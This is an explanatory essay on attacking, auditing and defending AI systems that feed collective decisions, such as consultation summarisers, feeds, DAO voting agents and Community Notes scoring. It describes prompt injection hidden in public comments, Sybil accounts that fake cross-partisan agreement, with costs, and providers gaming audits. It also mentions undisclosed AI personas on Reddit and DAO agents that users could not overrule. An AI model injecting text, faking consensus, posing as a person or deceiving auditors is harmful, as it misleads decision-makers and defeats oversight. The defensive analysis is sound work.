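# Red-teaming, auditing and detecting manipulation in AI systems that influence collective decisions

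## AI systems in collective decisions, and the pressure on them

A collective decision is a choice made for a group using input from many people. Examples include elections, public consultations, the peer review of scientific papers and crowd ratings. Until recently, people did all the work between input and decision: officials read letters, clerks counted ballots and editors chose front-page stories. AI systems now do part of this work, and sometimes they join the discussion or cast a vote. So anyone who wants a particular outcome has a reason to try to influence the AI system as well as the participants.

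### Where AI enters

AI is most commonly used in collective decisions as an aggregator, a system that turns many people's votes, ratings or texts into one result. The UK government runs about 500 consultations a year, which take about 75,000 days of human analysis, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). To cut that time, the government built Consult, a tool that runs on a large language model. According to *Consult* (May 2025), a technical record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the tool labels each response as for or against the proposal, draws themes from batches of responses, merges duplicate themes into one list, rewrites the list in neutral wording and matches every response to the themes on that list. Civil servants check the output and can change it. Horton (2025) reported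 in *Government-built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, and that review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The government plans to offer the tool to all departments in 2027, according to the waitlist notice *Consult* (2026).

Some aggregators score items instead of summarising text. Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking system on X, uses a bridging algorithm, which rewards items supported by people who usually disagree, rather than items with the most votes.

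AI also selects what people read before they decide. On X, an algorithm picks and orders the posts in the default feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users in the summer of 2023 to spend about seven weeks on either that feed or a chronological one, assigned at random; 4,965 people finished. Users switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalty did not change. Users switched in the opposite direction showed no comparable shift, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. These effects occurred without any attack on X, but they give some idea of how useful control over a feed would be to someone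 promoting a cause.

Finally, an AI system can take part in collective decisions. Arbitrum, a blockchain network, has a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members vote online on shared funds and rules). Event Horizon (2024), which ran a pool of voting power there, reported in its forum thread that users had created over 120 AI agents within weeks of launch. Users told their agents what they cared about, and the agents read the proposals and voted. In principle users could overrule their agents, though one wrote that every attempt had failed. Another member objected that the DAO had approved a plan to bring in more people, not to have agents vote on behalf of people who weren't interested. Shreves, in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, counts the experiment among several that collapsed between September 2025 and March 2026. An AI can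 also take part as a persona, an account that passes for a person. For example, researchers put undisclosed AI accounts into a Reddit debate forum, and one of them posed as a rape victim (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

### A city with 5,000 comments

A hypothetical city has to decide what to do with an old bus depot. It asks residents for ideas and receives 5,000 comments. A language model reads them, writes a two-page summary and ranks the proposals by the number of comments in favour of each. Councillors see the summary and the top of the ranking, and few will read further.

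Real places do something similar. Bowling Green, Kentucky, used a language model to sort nearly 4,000 responses about the city's next 25 years, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. In England, Greater Cambridge and five other planning authorities have tried a summarising tool named PlanAI. One of them, Greenwich, had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents to process, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). PlanAI does not weight one view over another. The invented city also uses AI to produce a ranking, which people will fight over.

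Suppose a developer wants a car park on the site. The developer could game the metric, which means raising a measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure. If the model counts a comment as support for every proposal the comment mentions with approval, the developer's friends can write about street trees, bus times and the swimming pool, and praise the car park in each comment. This raises the car park's score without adding to its supporters. A more direct method is prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a comment might tell the summariser to describe the car park as the residents' favourite. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated attacks of this kind on a model that writes consensus statements for a group, and found that their success depends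 on how opinion divides and on the rhetoric of the injected text.

The developer could also flood the comments through a Sybil attack, in which one person acts through many accounts that pass for different people. The apparent agreement that results is called synthetic consensus. Event Horizon had a Sybil incident when only about 30 voters turned out. The operator argued that each new agent would make the next attempt harder, but that holds only if new agents belong to new people, which is what a Sybil attacker fakes.

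The last route is through whoever checks the system. Suppose the city lets the company that supplied the model choose and pay the reviewer. The reviewer wants to be hired again next year, and so finds little wrong. This is called capture, where an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees, and it can happen without a bribe. The developer may have had no part in it and still benefit, because nobody is examining the comments closely.

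### Writing down the attacker

A threat model describes an attacker, usually by their goal, knowledge, access and budget. For example, *DiscourseFlip* (2026) studies attacks against chatbots that look up documents before answering. Its attacker wants to promote or discredit a topic, cannot see inside the search system or the model, and can only add or alter documents in the collection. The budget allows at most M poisoned documents and limits how much of each can be text aimed at the model. The paper justifies the cap on documents by arguing that mass tampering is hard to keep up without someone noticing.

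The city needs at least two of these, because the developer and the supplier want different things.

| | The developer | The supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Move the car park from second place to first | Keep the contract, so keep faults from the council |
| Knowledge | The published ranking rule, but not the model or its instructions | Everything, including known faults |
| Access | The comment form, like any resident | The software, the logs and the choice of reviewer |
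| Budget | A few hundred pounds, and the risk of exposure | The reviewer's fee and the prospect of more work |

Writing this down lets the city estimate what an attack would cost. Suppose a library leads with 620 favourable comments and the car park has 480. The developer needs 141 more to put the car park first. If a believable fake resident costs £3, the attack costs £423. This cost depends on the gap between first and second place, and hardly at all on the total of 5,000 comments. The city could raise the price by checking addresses, or it could stop treating a lead of 140 as meaningful. Keeping the ranking rule secret would help less, since anyone can compare the published ranking with the comments. None of these measures would stop the supplier, who doesn't need fake residents to manipulate the ranking.

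Organisations can easily leave out deliberate manipulation when they assess an AI system's risks. DSIT's list of risks for Consult includes bias in the model, opaque reasoning, specialist vocabulary and the legal need to consider every response properly, but not people trying to manipulate the results.

### Four defences

Red-teaming is an attempt, with permission, to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. The city's red team would copy an old set of comments, add 141 of its own and see whether the order flips. A flip would show that the system can be broken, while an unchanged order would show only that this attack by this team failed.

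An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria by a party outside the organisation examined (the auditee). An auditor might draw 200 comments at random and require the model to put nine in ten under the right proposal. Consult's builders ran a similar test, but they ran it themselves, so it was not an independent audit. The tool matched a senior adviser's choice of themes 62% of the time, against 70–73% for two human readers. In *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the government reported F1 scores (a measure of agreement that runs up to 1) of 0.79 and 0.82 for the later water review, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers. These are decent scores for sorting, but they don't measure whether 141 of the comments came from one desk, so a system could pass such an audit and still fail a red-team test.

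Detection tries to establish whether someone is attacking the system now. It usually looks for coordinated behaviour, meaning that several accounts act more alike or with closer timing than independent users would. After its Sybil incident, Event Horizon announced that it would track network addresses, compare what users told their agents, and freeze suspicious clusters. It admitted that this made the pool more centralised. Detection also has to work on incomplete evidence while the comment period is open, and a false alarm silences a real resident.

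Institutional diversity is oversight by several bodies that differ in funding, method, access and appointment. If one body misses a fault or has a reason to overlook it, another may catch it. The city, for example, might give the raw comments to a university team and the local newspaper as well as to its paid reviewer. Three reviewers on the supplier's payroll would not provide this diversity, because they would all depend on the same funder.

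### What does not count as manipulation

All of this requires distinguishing manipulation from ordinary attempts to influence a decision. A workable test is whether an act succeeds by deceiving the system, or the people who rely on it, about who is speaking, how many people support a view, what a piece of text is for, or whether the checker is independent.

Ordinary strategic voting counts as permitted. For example, a resident who most wants a concert hall but thinks it has no chance might write in support of a library to stop a car park from being chosen. She speaks once, in her own name. Social choice theorists also call this "manipulation", and many of their theorems are about it, so the word needs to be used carefully.

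Model error can distort a summary without any attacker. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions from US participants and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. In Northeastern University's *Community Voices and AI*, a summary of community comments contained a quotation that no respondent had written. If the library's supporters are missing from the city's summary, sabotage is a possible explanation, but probably not the first to check. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes removing the suspected comments, generating the text again and seeing what changes. This shows which comments affected the summary, but not why people wrote them.

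Honest mobilisation is the hard case. The bus drivers' union wants to keep the depot and sends its members a template comment, which 700 of them submit word for word on the same evening. This is coordinated behaviour by the definition above, and a detector ought to flag it, but it is also 700 real people choosing to say the same thing. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) points out that duplicates are normal in open comment periods. It is sensible to report these as 700 people making one argument.

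Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the details. It does if the union submits comments for members it never asked, even if most of them would have agreed. It also does if the template contains a hidden instruction to the model, even though every sender is real. A harder case is when software rewrites the template into 700 different letters and each member approves one. The head count is right, but the city will think that 700 people composed their views independently. I would not call that fraud, but the city should know that the letters came from one template.

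A dispute in California concerned much the same point. In June 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy software. The consultant behind the campaign said it had informed residents and made it easy for them to object. According to Planning Magazine, the agency wrote to roughly 175 of the senders. A Los Angeles Times investigation, which GovTech ran as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that five replied, of whom two confirmed their message and three knew nothing about it. *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (QOSHE, 2026) adds that the agency's own director received thanks for his "opposition".

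Five replies are too few to establish what share of the 20,000 comments was false, and it remains unclear how the campaign used AI. It is also uncertain whether the comments decided the 7–5 vote against the rules, because a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. In *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), a release from the Sierra Club, which had backed the rules, state senator Ben Allen described the abuse as false or misleading comments submitted under constituents' names. The test should be whether the person named had agreed to the comment, which matters much more than whether a person or a program wrote it.

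### Kinds of evidence

Field experiments change something for randomly chosen people in real life, so they can establish cause. The study of X's feed is one, and its results apply to US users of the 2023 feed. Records of live systems, like those from Arbitrum and Los Angeles, involve real attackers with real stakes, but they include only the attacks that somebody noticed, and it is hard to establish cause from them.

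Audits can cover systems whose owners would never agree to an experiment. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run test accounts and record what the system shows them. They can do this from outside the system, but how well it works depends on how closely the accounts resemble real users. Audits required by law may reach internal data, but the auditor may not report truthfully. One way to test this is a back-check, which is an unannounced second measurement.

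Laboratory tests allow clean comparisons, such as 18 models on the same opinions, but the setting is artificial. Simulations on real code or records can replay events with few resources. *DAO-AI* (2025) ran an AI voter on past DAO proposals and found that it agreed with the final outcome about 93% of the time. But if most proposals pass, an agent that always votes yes would also score well, and a replay can't show how people would react to a new voter. Proofs are the only evidence that can cover every possible attack, including those no one has thought of, but they apply only if the real system satisfies their assumptions.

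## What theory proves about manipulation and about audits

Theorists have known since the 1970s that, for most collective decisions, every aggregation rule can be manipulated. Later work proved similar limits on keeping out fake accounts, scoring people who know how the score works, and auditing a company that knows the audit questions.

### Voting rules

The best-known result about manipulation is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1973 and 1975. It concerns rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter and return one winner. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. It is dictatorial if one particular voter's top choice always wins. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) states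 the theorem in this form: if there are at least three options, and each wins under some set of ballots, then only a dictatorial rule is strategy-proof. The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking without ties and that the rule doesn't use chance.

The Borda count shows how this works. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, her second gets 1 and her last gets 0. Suppose five people vote and alphabetical order breaks ties.

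| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three voters rank A > B > C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two voters rank B > C > A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins 7 to 6. If one of the first three voters reports A > C > B instead, B loses a point and ties with A at 6, and A wins because ties are broken alphabetically. By pretending to prefer C to B, the voter gets her first choice instead of her second.

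She has voted once and in her own name, so this is the permitted kind of strategic voting. But anyone who treats the ballots as a record of opinion will overestimate how popular C is.

Each way around the theorem drops one of its conditions. With only two options, a simple majority vote is strategy-proof. If the options lie on a line, like the size of a budget, and everyone prefers figures closer to their own ideal, taking the median is also strategy-proof, because a voter who is already above the median gains nothing by naming a higher figure. Chance offers only a limited way out. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) describes Gibbard's later result that if a strategy-proof rule uses chance, and never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one, it amounts to drawing a voter by lottery and choosing her favorite option. A city that decided the future of its bus depot this way would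 get honest answers, but one resident's preference would determine the outcome.

Replacing ballots with free text doesn't prevent manipulation. Gibbard's 1973 proof covers any procedure that uses people's actions, and no chance, to select one of three or more outcomes. A language model that reads comments and picks a winning proposal is such a procedure if it always gives the same output for the same input. Unless one person dictates the result, a person's best comment will sometimes depend on what everyone else writes.

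Computer scientists proposed a different defence, which was to make useful false ballots hard to find rather than impossible. Under some voting rules the search is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) argues that the search can be this hard even for small groups of manipulators, under rules where finding the winner is easy.

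NP-hardness offers limited protection against manipulation because it concerns only the worst cases as elections grow large. With three options, a voter has only five false rankings to try. In the Borda example, one of the five works for each of A's three supporters, and B's supporters already have what they want. A random voter who submitted a random false ranking would therefore succeed 12% of the time (three fifths times one fifth). *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random false ranking from a random voter also succeeds with non-negligible probability under any rule that is far from being a dictatorship and from having only two possible winners. That probability can shrink as the electorate grows, and the proof assumes that voters' opinions are random, which isn't true of real voters. Still, a defence that sometimes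 fails against random guessing won't do much against deliberate manipulation.

### Fake accounts

So far this section has assumed that each voter has one ballot. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur concluded that a computer network cannot in practice enforce this without some central authority.

In his model, participants know each other only through messages. Someone deciding whether to accept a new account can ask an authority, test the account herself, or rely on accounts she has already accepted to vouch for it. A test can prove that two accounts belong to different people only if it makes them do something that one person could not. For instance, a website might make each account solve a computing puzzle within a minute. But then anyone with 200 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate user can run 200 accounts. If the site tests accounts at different times, there is no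 limit, because the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine.

Requiring existing accounts to vouch for newcomers works no better. If a newcomer needs ten vouches, an attacker who gets ten accounts accepted can then admit as many more as they like. Douceur found that a network could keep fake accounts out if all participants had nearly equal resources, they all ran their checks at the same moment, and the number of vouches required exceeded the number of bad participants. He thought these conditions were unrealistic for any large system.

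The proof is about computers, but the argument also applies to a public consultation, where the scarce resources are time and money. AI text generators have greatly reduced the time and money needed to write distinct comments. The remaining option is to rely on an authority, such as a register of residents. Douceur pointed out that many systems already do this implicitly. For example, a site that counts network addresses depends on the bodies that allocate them, and an unrelated technical change could undo the protection. Event Horizon's address tracking has the same weakness.

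A voting rule can resist fake accounts without checking identity, but only by ignoring how many votes each option gets, which is usually what the organisers wanted to know. Suppose the options are the library and the car park, accounts are free, and an extra vote never hurts the option it supports. To give the car park's supporters no reason to add accounts, the rule must give the car park no benefit from any vote after its first. The same goes for the library. The result with 4,999 votes for the library and one for the car park must therefore be the same as with one vote each.

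### People who know how they are scored

People can also change what they show about themselves. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a "jury" and a "contestant". The jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. The contestant reads the rule and may change her features, but doing so can reduce her payoff. Acceptance is worth +1 to her and rejection −1, so she changes her features to turn a rejection into an acceptance if the smallest reduction needed is less than 2. The jury wants to judge people by their original features.

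Their example is that the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school. If a school selected pupils on this basis, parents would buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, admission is worth 2 to a family, and each book costs 0.04. A family will then buy up to 49 books to get in, since 50 would cost as much as admission is worth. The school can respond by requiring 150 books. Families that started with 101 or more will meet the requirement and the others won't, so the school admits the children it wanted.

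The drawback is that families with 101 to 149 books must now buy some they don't need. The approach also relies on the school knowing the price of books. If some families can buy them at half price, they will reach 150 from as few as 51.

When costs work like this, with each state having a set cost however a person got there, Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method that learns a nearly optimal rule from examples. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can always find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that small changes would not improve. Like the hardness results for manipulators, these are worst-case results, so designers may still find good rules in practice. Hardt and colleagues tested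 their method on real spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using simulated spammers who adapt. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were somewhat wrong.

The trick the developer's friends use in the bus depot example also fits the model, since adding a sentence of praise takes them almost no effort. Hardt and colleagues don't consider keeping the rules secret a robust solution, partly because rules leak.

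### Goodhart's law

The books in the attic are a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways this happens, and both *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise their classification.

The regressional form arises because a measure contains some error, so whatever scores highest has probably been lucky. Suppose a conference ranks papers by reviewers' scores, and half of the variation in scores comes from how lenient the reviewers were. A paper that scores 4 points above average is probably only about 2 points better than average. The organisers can correct for this on average, but they can't tell which papers had the lenient reviewers.

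In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it. A shopping site might notice that 200-word reviews are more useful than 20-word ones and start ranking reviews by length. The top-ranked reviews will then be 10,000 words long, and many will be copied from the product manual.

In the causal form, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For instance, proposals that residents care about attract many replies. If the city reminds people to reply to neglected proposals, it will get more replies, but residents won't care more about the proposals.

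In the adversarial form, somebody games the measure on purpose, as the developer does. Designers can look for the other problems in past data, but adversarial failures may not show up there because they begin when someone has a reason to cause them.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the real goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how common very large errors are. A one-to-five star rating from a verified buyer can be wrong by at most four stars, whereas a raw count of likes can be wrong by a million if someone owns a million bots. This is a reason to cap what any one source can contribute to a score, even if the cap makes the score slightly less accurate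 in ordinary conditions.

### Auditing someone who knows the questions

The party being audited also has a reason to game the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the company's advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches and deleted what came up. The regulators' search results then looked clean, although Meta had not filtered scams systematically.

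Most of the theory deals with models that give yes-or-no answers. Suppose the city's model drops comments it classifies as off-topic, and an auditor suspects that it drops a larger share of renters' comments than of homeowners'. The difference between the shares of comments it keeps from the two groups is called the demographic parity gap, and researchers use it as their standard test case.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, considered a supplier who changes the model after the audit. The new model has to give the same answers the auditor recorded, or the auditor could expose the switch by repeating the questions. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every model that fits the recorded answers has a gap close to the auditor's estimate.

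A random sample can easily fail this test. Suppose there are 2,000 comments from renters, the auditor tests 1,000 of them, and the model keeps 600. The estimate of 60% is good at the time of the audit. But the supplier can later change how the model treats the other 1,000 comments, so the share kept could end up anywhere from 30% to 80%.

Choosing questions carefully can help an auditor who knows what kind of model is being audited. Suppose the filter drops comments below a certain length, somewhere between 1 and 1,000 words. By halving the range each time, the auditor can find the cut-off in about ten questions and then know how the filter treats every other comment. Yan and Zhang found the best deterministic questioning strategy for the general case, but computing it is intractable, so they also offered a workable approximation.

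This advantage disappears with flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model can produce any pattern of answers, no questioning strategy beats a random sample, because one answer gives no information about the others. After the audit, the range of possible gaps has a width of 2 minus the tested fractions of both groups. If the auditor tests 10% of the renters' comments and 10% of the homeowners', the width is 1.8, compared with 2 before the audit. In their experiments with four types of model on three datasets, the more flexible models were harder to audit, though the effect was weaker on a dataset about criminal reoffending.

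Those were mostly simple models and decision trees, and language models are far more flexible. This is discouraging, but it is a worst case. At the extremes of that range, the model would keep every untested comment from one group and drop every untested comment from the other, which residents would probably notice. The auditor could also ask new questions later. The paper concludes that regulators need more than the ability to ask questions and read the answers.

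A supplier might give the auditor different answers from the ones it gives users. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied auditors who bring their own labelled examples, such as comments that any reasonable filter would keep. They proved that if the supplier knows what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. The auditor therefore has to keep the examples private and can't rely on a public dataset.

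Private examples do not always prevent cheating. In the experiments on census records and photographs of celebrities, an auditee could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Enlarging the audit to as many as 5,000 questions prevented this in only one of four set-ups, where the model had to recognise smiles. The other tasks were harder, so even honest models made a fair number of mistakes. The auditor had to tolerate those mistakes, and the auditee could use that tolerance to hide the gap.

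The 2026 paper by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues attacks the problem by hiding the questions. In an ordinary audit with 400 questions, split evenly between two groups, an auditee can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing just two answers. The auditor can plant some control questions whose true answers they know from elsewhere. If there are *k* controls, the auditee changes *m* of *n* answers, and each control has a probability *q* of passing unrecognised, then the probability of catching the auditee is

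1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

With five controls and *q* at 0.8, two changed answers out of 400 give a 2% chance of detection.

Under the new protocol, the auditor and auditee agree on a much longer list of questions. The auditee answers all of them and locks in the answers cryptographically. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a secret random selection using private information retrieval, which prevents a database's owner from seeing which entries someone looks up. An auditee who wants to cheat therefore has to falsify answers across the whole list. For racial differences in the reoffending data, with 20 controls, the protocol raises the calculated chance of detection from 37% to 60%. On a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases, the chance rises only from about 1.5% to 2.8%, even with 50 controls. These figures come from applying the formulas to real data, not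 from auditing a real company.

The auditee still knows the long list, so it could behave well on the list and badly elsewhere. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a method that avoids this by using the answers given to actual users. The provider commits to each question and answer as it happens, and later proves cryptographically that the gap across all of them is below a limit, without revealing the answers. The method requires the provider to cooperate, and a dishonest provider will do that only if forced.

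### Making cheating unprofitable

Since no audit catches everything, the penalty matters too. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes adding the risk of an audit to models like the one about the school and its books. The basic calculation is short. Suppose that cheating is worth *G* to the auditee, that an inspection takes place with probability *p* and detects the cheating with probability *d*, and that the penalty is *F*. A cheat can expect *G* − *p* × *d* × *F*, while an honest auditee gains nothing. Honesty therefore pays better when

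*p* × *d* × *F* > *G*

With a 20% chance of inspection and an 80% chance of detection, the overall chance of getting caught is 16%, so the penalty must exceed 6.25 million to outweigh a gain of 1 million. If the auditee also has to hand back the gain, that counts as part of the penalty, and a fine of more than 5.25 million is enough.

The required penalty grows quickly as the detection rate falls. At the 2% rate from the example with two changed answers, it would be about 250 million. Hiding the questions lowers the penalty, from roughly 13.7 million to 8.3 million at the rates calculated for the reoffending data. A regulator could also lower it by inspecting more often, which may be easier than persuading a court to impose a huge fine.

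The calculation assumes that the auditee knows these odds, cares only about the average result and can pay the penalty, and that the auditor reports everything they find. A fine of 6 million deters a company with assets of 3 million no more than a fine of 3 million does, and a fine may not deter an anonymous attacker with 141 fake accounts at all. If the auditor reports only half of what they find, the penalty needed in the original example doubles to 12.5 million. Back-checks in the Indian state of Gujarat found that underreporting by auditors is a real problem.

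### From possible to likely

These proofs all concern what someone could do, and a system can be manipulable in theory even if hardly anyone manipulates it. A single strategic ballot can swing an election with five voters, but it will rarely change one with 5,000. Douceur proved that an attacker can create extra accounts, but he didn't estimate what an account costs in any particular system. The results on audits cover suppliers willing to do anything to pass, but don't show how many suppliers are like that. Applying the deterrence condition also requires measuring the gain and the detection rate. To find out what an attack costs, researchers have to try it on the code or data of a real system, as they have done with Community Notes and AI leaderboards.

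## Simulated attacks on Community Notes and on AI leaderboards

Community Notes is easier to attack in a simulation than most systems, because X publishes both the scoring code and the ratings. Contributors write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The public sees a note only if its score passes the threshold for "Helpful" status. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes and given 126.9 million ratings. Only 7.9% of the notes had "Helpful" status, and 88% still needed more ratings.

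### How a note gets its score

The scoring rule starts from a prediction of how rater *u* will rate note *n*, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of all raters to approve of notes, and i_u is how generous this rater usually is. The f terms are the positions of the rater and the note on a single viewpoint scale. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The remaining term, i_n, is the support for the note that generosity and shared viewpoint don't explain. X uses i_n as the note's score and generally shows the note if that score exceeds 0.40.

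A computer places raters on a scale by finding the set of numbers that best reproduces the ratings they gave, so people who like the same notes end up close together. Nobody labels the raters, but in practice the scale mostly tracks political orientation. The technique, called matrix factorisation, became famous through a Netflix competition to predict film ratings.

The fitting procedure also penalizes large numbers. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for the i terms and 0.03 for the f terms. Because the penalty on the viewpoint terms is smaller, the procedure uses viewpoint to explain the ratings as far as it can, and i_n accounts only for what is left over.

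A small example shows the effect. Suppose that μ is 0.17, every rater has a generosity of 0.17 (both are typical values on X), and raters stand at either +0.5 or −0.5. If those positions stay fixed, the rule gives these scores:

| Ratings | i_n | Shown? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 raters at +0.5, all "helpful" | 0.28 | No |
| 700 raters at +0.5, all "helpful" | 0.29 | No |
| 35 at +0.5 "helpful", 35 at −0.5 "not helpful" | 0.14 | No |
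| 35 at +0.5 and 35 at −0.5, all "helpful" | 0.57 | Yes |

Scoring a note means fitting a straight line to a chart with the raters' positions along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The slope of the line is f_n, and its height at position zero is i_n, which is roughly how much someone in the middle would like the note. If all the approval comes from raters at +0.5, a sloping line fits well and i_n stays low, but if approval comes from both sides, only a flat, high line fits.

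In the second row, another 630 supporters from the same side add 0.01 to the score, so a crowd of identical fake (Sybil) accounts is nearly useless. An attacker needs accounts that appear to disagree with each other.

### Manufacturing agreement

Selvam and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get such accounts. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern there.

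An attacker can choose an account's position because it depends only on the account's ratings. To place an account at −0.4, the attacker rates notes the way a person at −0.4 would. X releases the ratings 48 hours late, so the attacker has to guess where a new note will end up on the scale. The researchers trained a small model to predict this from the note's text alone. It was only moderately accurate, but that was enough. In their simulation, 100 accounts each rated 100 existing notes and ended up spread between −0.4 and +0.4.

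Once the accounts have established their positions, they all support the same note, and the scoring rule counts this as agreement across the divide. For a set of real notes less than two weeks old, the researchers estimated how many added ratings would raise each note's score above 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten added ratings.

| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Accounts between −1 and +1 |
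| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.05 (the "Not Helpful" threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (everything below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that the attacker's accounts can take any position that real users hold. The simulated accounts never got beyond about 0.4 in either direction, so the 7.0% figure is better supported. The accounts' exact positions matter less. When the researchers moved each account at random by up to 0.15 from its ideal position, the attack needed at most one more rating in 99% of cases.

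Most of the vulnerable notes were borderline, and raters had clearly rejected none of them. A note with a low score may be accurate but lack support from one side, so 31.6% is not the share of false notes that an attacker could publish.

The researchers also found that rating a note "not helpful" can raise its score. Approval from the 70 raters at +0.5 produced a score of 0.28. If a new rater at +1 also approves, the score rises to 0.29, but if she rates the note "not helpful" instead, it rises to 0.33.

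This happens because a rater at +1 would be expected to approve of a note that leans her way. Her rejection is evidence that the note doesn't lean that way, so the algorithm attributes more of the 70 approvals to the note's quality. On the chart, her low rating pulls down the right-hand end of the line. The line pivots around the cluster at +0.5, so it rises on the other side, including at zero. The effect appears only when the existing raters are tightly bunched and the newcomer is further out on the same side. It could still mislead an investigator, who would naturally look for suspicious accounts among the note's supporters.

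### What the attack costs

Selvam and colleagues estimate the price of manipulating one note as follows:

cost = model + (ratings × accounts per rating × price of an account) + (ratings × price of a rating)

With ten ratings, this comes to $0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05), or $30.50. Training the model costs almost nothing, so it is counted as $0. The $3 pays for one month of a prepaid phone plan, since each account needs a verified number. The $0.05 pays for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage.

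This estimate is too low for an attacker starting from scratch. Accounts have to be six months old before they can rate notes, and keeping ten phone numbers for that long would cost $180. The estimate also leaves out the ratings that give the accounts their positions, which add $50 of labour at 100 ratings per account. The total of about $230 is still very little for anyone with a serious interest in what people believe about a news story. An attacker who already has suitable accounts would pay less.

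Accounts are the largest expense under any of these assumptions, so a good defence should force the attacker to use more of them. Stricter identity checks would do this, but they would also exclude real contributors. A higher threshold would delay good notes, which are already slow to appear. Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours, by which time most people who will see the post have seen it.

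X chose a different fix. It already invites some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". It now calculates a second score from only these invited ratings and holds a note back if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X invites them to rate. If X invited a random 1% of contributors for each note, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to have ten invited, which would raise the cost of the accounts from $30 to $3,000.

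The 1% figure is illustrative, and the argument for the fix comes from the cost model, not from a repeat of the attack against the new rule. The hundredfold increase may be optimistic because the second score uses fewer ratings, so each fake rating that gets in counts for more. Fake accounts may also answer every invitation, while real contributors ignore many.

### Hiding good notes

Truong and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which raters try to keep helpful notes from appearing. They simulated 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, in patterns that match the real data. This let them assign each note a true quality and check whether the algorithm recovered it, which is impossible with real notes.

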